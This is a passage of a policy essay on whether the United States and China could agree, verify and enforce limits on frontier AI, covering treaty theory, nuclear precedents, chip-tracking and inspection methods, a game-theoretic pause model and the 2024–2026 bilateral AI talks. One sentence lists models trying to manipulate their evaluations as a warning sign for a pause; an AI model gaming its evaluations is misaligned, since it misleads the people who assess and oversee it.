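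Keohane and Martin ask why governments would put so much money and reputation into institutions if institutions had little effect. Mearsheimer suggests that American policymakers find realism distasteful, which Keohane and Martin find hard to reconcile with realism's influence on policy debates. They also recall his 1990 forecast that NATO and the European Community would weaken without a Soviet threat. By 1995, the Community had become the European Union and admitted three new members, and NATO was studying how to enlarge. Keohane and Martin accept that institutions grow out of power and interests, but argue that an institution's existence still makes a difference when power and interests are the same.

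Institutionalists cite Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, which found that compliance depended on the kind of rule and that rules about ships' tanks greatly reduced deliberate discharges. Inspectors can check a tank more easily than they can detect oil dumped at night, and AI chips are likewise easier to inspect than ideas. John Duffield found that NATO's rules kept its members' conventional forces more stable than theories based on power alone could explain. Lisa Martin's study of the 1982 Falklands War found that Britain won sanctions against Argentina from its European partners partly by linking them to a dispute over the European budget.

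Keohane and Martin admit that this research is hard because institutions rarely change while everything else stays the same. None of these cases involves a great power giving up an advantage over its main rival. In his 1984 book, Keohane expected substantial cooperation among advanced market economies, most of which were American allies. The evidence makes it hard to argue that institutions never matter, but it does not show how much they could restrain two countries competing for military supremacy.

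### The fight over terms

Political scientists often assigned a different game to each issue, treating arms control as a prisoner's dilemma and technical standards as a coordination game. Fearon (1998) objects in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly every issue involves both problems in sequence. States first have to choose among many possible agreements that favor different states, and then they face the temptation to cheat on the one they chose.

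Fearon's main result is awkward for institutionalists. The shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will apply for longer. Suppose a state can sign an agreement worth 4 a round today, or accept 2 a round while it holds out for an agreement worth 4.5. If it is sure the rival will give way after m rounds, waiting is worthwhile when δ^m is at least 0.8, where δ is the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one. A government with a δ of 0.7 signs at once, while one with a δ of 0.9 will wait up to two rounds, and one with a δ of 0.99 up to 22. Patient governments, which would keep an agreement most reliably, may therefore be the slowest to reach one. Each side also has a reason to bluff about the least it would accept.

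Better inspection may not persuade Jonas, the sceptic who doubted that the two governments would ever agree on terms. Reliable inspection makes an agreement more valuable to both sides, but it also makes the agreement more durable, which gives them more reason to fight over the exact terms. Delay is a particular problem in AI because the clusters that inspectors need to find get smaller every year.

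Keohane and Martin had already conceded that early institutionalists paid too little attention to this problem. They suggest that institutions can help by making one possible agreement stand out, so that negotiators converge on it. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* instead proposes negotiating about discrete problems, such as autonomous weapons. A narrower subject leaves less to bargain over, but the agreement then doesn't cover most of the danger from frontier AI.

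### Easy promises

States keep most of the treaties they sign, often without any threat of punishment. Scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that enforcement matters less than theorists had thought. They argue that states usually break rules because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or circumstances have changed. Their proposed remedies are consultation, technical help and openness. Openness also discourages deliberate cheating, because states expect to gain less from cheating if they think they will be caught.

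Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept the record of compliance but dispute what it means. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that those orchestras chose easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, and argue that most treaties are shallow.

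Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of no more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts deepen. The argument allows for deep cooperation but implies that it needs stronger enforcement, and Downs and colleagues see very little evidence that states have achieved it without that.

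A good record on hotlines and shared accident reports would therefore be little evidence that states would comply with a halt. Every country would comply with a cap on training compute set above what any developer planned to use, so that compliance would also be little evidence. An observer could learn whether states can keep a demanding AI agreement only by seeing them keep one that stopped a training run somebody badly wanted.

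### Three nuclear precedents

Nuclear arms control is the closest thing to a test of either school's view. Its history includes a failure to agree, a long success, and a limit that both sides eventually abandoned.

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country and refer violators for punishment that no great power could veto. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing bombs first, then introducing controls. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never carried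 out because the Soviet Union did not consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Realists can easily explain why the Baruch Plan failed. It asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States kept its bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. Fearon's theory also fits, since much of the quarrel was about sequence and the veto, and he argues that his theory explains the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation do. We can't tell from this case whether the states would have cheated, because they never reached an agreement. It is also unclear whether they seriously tried to reach one. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and the United States carried out a nuclear test at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech. If feasibility is defined as assuming a serious attempt, the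 Baruch Plan is weaker evidence against cooperation than its fame suggests.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five countries could keep their weapons, and every other member promised not to acquire any. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2020, nine countries had them. Four of the nine were outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

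Institutionalists can point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections gave nervous neighbours some assurance about one another, and that they improved after a failure. Iraq was a member when it ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. Realists can reply that both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and used alliances and pressure to stop them. Downs and colleagues' argument also applies, since many members had no plans to build a weapon. The treaty did not require Washington or Moscow to give up an advantage over the other. It is therefore a better precedent for an agreement in which the United States and China keep frontier AI from everyone else than for one in which they restrain themselves.

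The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them under on-site inspection. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States, which is hard to explain if states always refuse to give up more than their rivals. A realist might answer that the treaty removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and that the Soviet economy could no longer support the competition.

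The inspections ended in 2001. American officials later said Russia had begun testing a forbidden missile in the late 2000s, and the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019, also objecting that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles. If the American account is right, Russia benefited for about a decade from cheating that better monitoring might have exposed sooner. The treaty still removed a whole class of missiles for most of three decades.

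Both schools can claim part of this record, but a state that cheated on either treaty could not expect to win outright. A few illegal missiles would not have disarmed a superpower, and a new nuclear state would still have faced American and Soviet arsenals many times larger. The precedents show that rivals can sometimes limit weapons when each could survive a breakout by the other. They offer almost no evidence about an agreement in which one successful breakout might bring outright victory, which is how many people picture superintelligence.

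### The same arguments about AI

In 2026 the London policy institute Chatham House argued for pessimism about cooperation on largely structural grounds. It says the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It judges enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both countries at present. It also argues that AGI promises the winner an advantage no rival could match, which combines worries about relative gains and a decisive breakout. It thinks lasting governance may emerge only in response to a crisis.

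The claim about American incentives is the weakest part of this case. Domestic regulation cannot slow a Chinese laboratory, so a government that feared Chinese systems would have reason to want a treaty whatever it did at home. The claim about model weights rules out one kind of inspection, but not methods that count chips or watch data centres from outside.

Chatham House also complains that international bodies lack the power to enforce rules. Keohane would not have expected them to have it, because in his theory states punish one another and institutions help mainly by telling them when to do so. Institutionalism has a bigger problem if governments no longer share a basic view of the facts, as they now do not. Chatham House argues that agreements cannot proceed without a common assessment of the risk, and the information that institutions supply can help create one only if governments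 believe it.

The classic texts focus on states and hardly consider companies. But even a sincere government cannot reassure a rival if it cannot find out what its own companies are doing. Regulators often rely on what developers choose to tell them. Chatham House cites estimates that the largest cloud companies will invest $527 billion in 2026, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.

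The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) took a position between the two schools. It predicted that rivalry would prevent any single world body for AI and recommended overlapping institutions, some open to all countries and others restricted to a few. It expected formal treaties to be impossible on many issues in the short and medium term, so progress would begin with non-binding principles. It also noted that rivals might choose whichever forum suited them or set up competing ones. Downs and colleagues' argument implies that non-binding principles are the easiest commitments to keep.

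In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) draws on her international work against money laundering, including as chair of Israel's authority in that field. She accepts the realist premise that the two governments do not trust each other and are unlikely to agree soon about privacy, censorship or military use. She argues that they need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, since neither would benefit from losing control of its own systems. She proposes that they agree on early warning signs and commit to slowing or pausing specified work when those signs appear. In her view, verification would be imperfect, but it could make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying became the rational choice.

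Wagman's proposal adds a brake to Keohane's repeated game. In the earlier formula, detection shortens k and penalties reduce what a cheat receives afterwards. Braking before a dangerous capability exists also answers part of Mearsheimer's objection, because the warning is meant to come before the point of no return. But many of her proposed signs, such as how much AI research AI systems do by themselves or how often models try to manipulate their evaluations, appear inside laboratories, so they are harder for a rival to see than unusual growth in compute.

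The two governments would also have to agree on the threshold that would trigger a pause. A country that was behind would want a threshold that its rival would reach first, and the leader would want one well above its current systems. Once signed, the pact would require little of either side until the warning signs appeared, so years of compliance would reveal little about its strength. It would then require a pause just when the reward for cheating was greatest and the leading country might believe it was closest to winning.

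## Could limits on AI be verified and enforced?

To check a limit on frontier AI, inspectors would have to find out where each country's chips are, what they are used for and how capable the resulting models are. They could do some of this now by visiting data centres and counting chips. Much of the technology that would let them check without learning a rival's secrets is still at the design stage.

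The European Union, the United States and China already have rules or programmes under which AI developers report on their own systems. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reports do not replace outside checks, and rivals would have even less reason to rely on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets a more demanding standard, that a method should work even against a state determined to hide a violation. By that standard, inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares complies with the rules and that the country has no undeclared computing, at either known or hidden data centres.

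### Finding the chips

New chips are the easier part to track because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate the production of specialised memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. China's growing domestic chip industry makes tracking harder, though Scher and colleagues still consider it quite feasible.

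Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from its size and power consumption, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Their draft treaty covers every cluster of more than 16, and finding the small ones would depend on sales records, domestic police and informants. Much of that information would come from the government under inspection, and they concede that the count of chips may be unreliable if that government tries to undermine it.

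*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote in 2024 and released more widely in June 2025, compares two ways of tracking chips after the first count. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which needs no new technology. Alternatively, servers at known places could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. The second method reveals only a chip's general location and needs no foreign visitors, but it works only if the owner cannot tamper with the chip.

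Some of the tools needed to verify limits on AI may be developed to enforce American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on chips' location, users and uses that the United States could introduce in about a year, and suggests that the same checks could help to monitor international agreements. These checks are a useful start, but methods that catch smugglers may not work against a government that has its best engineers trying to evade them.

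### Accounting for what the chips do

Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they know how much computing it could do in a month. The operator declares what the chips did, and the inspectors test the declaration. Both sides then look at how much chip time remains unexplained, and the site passes if that is too little for a forbidden training run.

How strict this test has to be depends on the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows runs of up to 10²⁴ operations, which would take a single H100 about 280,000 hours at the speed they assume. A site with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so such a run would use about 4% of them, and inspectors would have to account for the other 96%. If the operator could spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of the year's computing. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, they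 could leave almost a third of it unexplained. Looser limits are much easier to verify, which is one reason a person might consider a cap on the very largest runs feasible and a strict halt infeasible.

Inspectors could check a declaration of computing work by rerunning some of the work and comparing the results. They would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak information, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as very difficult to achieve. It considers limits on the connections between groups of chips especially promising. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so slow connections between groups would make large-scale training inefficient while still allowing ordinary use. To check the connections, inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's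 code.

This works well only as long as training is the dangerous activity. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, and that this made monitoring easier. That assumption now looks weaker. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. If running a model can advance AI, inspectors have to know what the model is working on as well as whether a new one is in training.

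### Testing the models

A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly than a limit on compute, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Tests on finished models come too late for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, though they could support a rule about which models a company may release.

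A government that tests a rival's model has to be sure that the model is the one in use. Inspectors could check this with a sealed mode that some Nvidia chips already offer, in which only code that both sides have approved can run and neither side can see the other's data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and adds that the science of testing is immature. Baker and colleagues distinguish between proving that a model scored below some level on a test and knowing that a model with that score is safe. If negotiators chose the wrong test, inspectors could apply it perfectly and still miss the danger.

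### Six ways to catch a violation

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are already common; none is proven against a hostile state |
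| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips; engineers still have to develop the analysis and suitable devices |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, and inspectors rerun samples of the work | Could be added to existing chips; researchers still have to link power use reliably to the work done |
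| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected, non-public channels | Ready to set up; results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to set up; results depend on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies, satellites and intercepts | In use for other treaties; third parties cannot easily check the findings |

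The three layers that depend on people are therefore available now, but nobody knows how well they would work. The three that depend on hardware might eventually give much stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until research makes substantial progress. For network taps, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would capture a cluster's traffic. That is still some way from equipment that both American and Chinese engineers have tested for weaknesses.

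Forecasts of when verification will be ready depend partly on how much access governments are expected to tolerate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the vast majority of its methods need years of research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Both can be true because access can replace technology. If governments let foreign inspectors live at their data centres, fairly simple tools may be enough. The less access they allow, the more verification depends on devices that don't exist yet.

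The timetable for secure chips has already slipped. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and still expected development to take two to five years.

### What a full treaty would require

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Larger runs would be illegal. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Because developers had released many of them publicly, the treaty would not recall them, but it would limit further training of existing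 models to 10²³ operations.

The 16-chip rule follows from these thresholds. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could do little that the treaty forbids. Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

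An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body under a Director-General would run it day to day and could tighten the thresholds for 30 days in an emergency. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. Once the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to admit inspectors whom both sides had approved. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

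However, the council has to agree by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Baruch Plan tried to remove this kind of veto, but the Soviet Union refused. The draft keeps the veto and relies on each power's own intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but it would be weaker evidence than a search could provide, and the other side would have to decide how to respond.

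Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their treaty would give up the American lead in AI, might leak sensitive information and would need a special arrangement for Taiwan, where TSMC makes its chips. Research is particularly hard to police. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview, but a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI unnoticed. One good idea can also undo years of monitoring. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that research on verification could become a guide for evaders, and that governments could misuse the tools.

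### How a pause runs out of time

Even good inspectors need time to notice that a country has broken the limits, and the other side needs time to respond. Gan models how much time is available and the downside of using it. In the model, two countries pause AI development when the follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it takes 12 months to catch up. It needs more than six months because 81% of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's knowledge, and less remains to absorb as the gap narrows.

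In Gan's main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and an unanswered breakout 3.2. Cheats whom the rival catches in time end up in the race. If P is the chance of getting caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0P + 3.2(1 − P)

which means that P must be at least 0.32. Detection doesn't have to be anywhere near certain to deter.

Suppose that monitoring of intensity m detects a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, and that the victim has w months in which a warning is still useful. The chance of a timely warning is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 0.32 when

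m ≥ 0.383/w

A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m in the example, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. So m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

The window shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies. Gan assumes companies keep installing chips, so total compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts in the second year has to close the same capability gap as one that starts on the first day, but has far more chips to do it with.

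| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Does the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The pause holds as long as the figure in the fourth column is at least 1.0, which is the value of a race. The catch-up time becomes shorter than the critical window in month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout in month 24, but its burden would outweigh the benefit of the pause.

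Small changes in the assumptions considerably shift the date when the pause fails. If the victim needs two months to restart its own programme, the pause fails after 10.9 months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and the pause cannot begin at the baseline cost of monitoring. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the pause lasts until month 25.5. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers another remedy by letting the council limit how many chips factories make each year. In Gan's model, a pause would have no time limit if compute did not grow during it.

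The most debatable assumption is that a 32% chance of detection is enough. At that rate a state loses on average by cheating, but a state that cheats still succeeds 68% of the time. A government that believed a rival's breakout would end its independence might insist that cheating succeed no more than 10% of the time. At the start of the pause, that would require monitoring worth 5.2 on Gan's scale, more than three times what either country gains. People who accept every number in the model could therefore still disagree about whether the pause is verifiable, depending on whether they want to deter a calculating rival or be protected from a reckless one.

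By the first person's standard, even the methods that rely on people might be enough. Three independent methods that each had a 12% chance of exposing a breakout in time would together have a 32% chance. But a state that terrified its scientists could defeat whistleblowing and interviews at once, and the methods would then not be independent.

How long a pause lasts also depends on what a follower gains from a breakout. In Gan's main calibration, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to the final milestone, because the leader restarts on schedule and works faster. So the follower is tempted to cheat only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the country could use it before the leader recovered. If a temporary lead is less valuable than Gan assumes, a pause would probably last longer than Gan's figures suggest.

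### Punishing a superpower

The punishment in Gan's model is a return to racing, and the threat deters only if the victim would carry it out. In the main example it would, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from staying paused while the rival advances. Those figures assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. If that chance rises above 53% and nothing else changes, the victim does better to stay paused, so the threat no longer deters the rival. In another of Gan's scenarios, a race that starts immediately carries an 80% risk, and at first no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, but the pause then holds only until month 10.4.

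Fear of AI can therefore make states more willing to sign a pause but less able to enforce it. Someone who becomes more worried about AI might reasonably consider agreement more likely and enforcement less likely to succeed.

Punishments that don't restart the race avoid this problem. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions, and would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If these failed, members could take further steps to disrupt a forbidden project. Gathering chips into known facilities would help by making them easier for a rival to disable. The draft also allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely. Baker and colleagues urge caution about inspection tools that could also serve as weapons, and suggest that several parties should have to approve their use. This requirement protects against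 abuse, but an accused state could withhold its approval if it is one of those parties.

Sanctions and export bans would seriously threaten a small country. The United States and China could also hurt each other with them, but each could retaliate, and sanctions usually take longer to work than the few months Gan's victim has. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this to keep the benefits of existing AI, even though it meant a shorter warning. Maria, the sceptic who expected good verification but weak enforcement, would find little in the draft to change her mind about a breakout by one of its two leading members.

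### What inspections give away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected country. Sometimes no level of openness does both. Gan cites this argument, but Gan's model counts only the resources monitoring uses and omits the danger of exposure.

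Suppose each country also loses 0.3 on Gan's scale, a fifth of what it gains from the pause, because of what inspectors learn. The most that either will spend on monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the critical window lengthens to 8.6 months, and the pause ends after about 12 months instead of 18.9. If that loss exceeds 0.64, neither country will sign. A modest fear of espionage can damage an agreement as much as a large rise in the cost of equipment.

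One danger of inspecting AI is that inspectors might steal a model's weights, its training data or the methods behind it. Technical research could greatly reduce this danger. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. However, a proof about a computation is useful only if inspectors also know that no other computation took place.

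Cryptography offers less protection against military attack, because a complete register of a country's data centres is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues present making data centres easier to disable as an advantage of their plan. A military might therefore object to the register even if inspectors couldn't read the weights. The largest sites are already visible from space, so the register would reveal most about smaller and military ones. The draft allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive facilities, but these are also the places where a rival would most expect a secret project.

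Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, respond most directly to this dilemma in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They turn what the two countries want to establish into specific claims that each could check, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Checking a narrow claim, such as that a developer ran an agreed test before releasing a model, exposes much less than an open-ended search. It also proves less, so the approach fits an agreement on testing better than a halt, where the important claim is that no secret project exists anywhere. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

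In 2023, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe made a related argument about technology with both civilian and military uses. They emphasise how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, which reveals a great deal about the economy and the armed forces if both rely on the technology. AI seems to present both problems, since the same chips can serve a hospital, train a forbidden model or plan an air strike.

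But engineers can partly make the uses easier to tell apart. Slow connections between groups of chips separate everyday use from large-scale training without anyone reading the code, and the draft treaty asks countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers for a similar reason. Negotiators can also choose to regulate activities that inspectors can recognise, in line with Shih and colleagues' emphasis on checkable claims. These measures don't make AI less embedded in the economy. As armies and companies come to depend on it more, both governments will have more to hide from inspectors and more to lose by shutting anything down.

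Other sceptics doubt the governments' intentions. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls as the only way to change Beijing's calculation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more hopeful about talks but warns that disputes over intent, access, verification and security could easily disrupt them.

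Shih and colleagues show that Chinese and Western specialists can work together on verification, and they call for engagement with public authorities and industry. This cannot refute McGuire, because scholars can agree on how to verify a promise that their governments have no intention of making. But McGuire's strategy of tighter export controls could make verification harder. It gives China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and inspectors would find two separate supply chains harder to follow than one.

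### Which disputes could research settle?

Engineers could resolve some of these disagreements without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues list open problems such as whether the data passing between a cluster's chips can be used to prove that the cluster did only the declared work, and how closely a data centre's power use should match a given task. A government or company could set up a trial data centre, ask one team to conceal a training run and another to find it, and publish how often the second team succeeded. A trial would also show what monitoring actually costs, a figure Gan has to assume.

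Rivals could do much of this work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies verification as a suitable subject for joint research. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Joint testing matters because a device that only American engineers have examined will not reassure the Chinese government, however well it performs.

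Some questions about verification and enforcement are political, and evidence about them has to come from what governments do rather than from laboratory results. They include whether China would let American inspectors into a military data centre, whether the United States would allow the reverse, and whether either would impose sanctions on the other over an ambiguous finding. The choice between a 32% and a 90% chance of catching a breakout in time is also political, because it depends on how much risk a country is willing to bear.

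The trade-off between openness and security is partly technical and partly political. Better cryptography and sensors can reduce how much inspectors learn, and a trial could measure the reduction. Each government would still have to decide whether to accept the remaining disclosure, and a government that expected the other side to cheat would probably refuse almost any amount.

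## What have governments agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. By early December 2026 they had agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, that their officials would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither had promised to slow or stop anything. The record is therefore some evidence about whether the two governments can agree, but very little about whether they could verify or enforce a limit.

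### The first attempt, in 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, they produced no joint statement, shared project or rules. Both sides called the session "constructive", but the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

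Accounts differ on why the Geneva talks led nowhere. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society is more critical of the American delegation. It says the channel didn't survive the change of American administration mainly because it was run by diplomats and security generalists who lacked the technical capacity or authority to deal with frontier models. In both accounts, the two governments never began bargaining over a limit, so the talks are weak evidence about what they could agree on if they seriously tried.

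In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." In mid-2026, Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It shows that they can agree on a statement when both would suffer from an accident and neither is known to want what they are ruling out. That makes it a shallow commitment in Downs and colleagues' sense. It would also be extremely hard to verify, since an inspector would need to see inside a nuclear power's command system.

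### Three summits in 2026

President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but that they were hard to put in place while the two countries were competing.

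The agreement became firmer in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the trade negotiations, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the AI part of their talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

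The U.S. and Chinese texts are nearly identical, apart from the name of the technology. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claims that both sides had agreed to use that term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that the governments have agreed to discuss systems far more capable than humans. Berkowitz also notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

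Both governments said the next exchange would take place in or before November. Early that month, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods of testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session. Neither government appears to have published an account of one, and on 24 November a caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November.

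The two governments' descriptions of the Shenzhen meeting differ more than their descriptions of the September meeting. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no military agreement.

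| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions, including chip controls |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal announcement; Trump said guardrails had come up | The leaders agreed to launch a dialogue between governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI" dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI incidents; AI must stay under human control |
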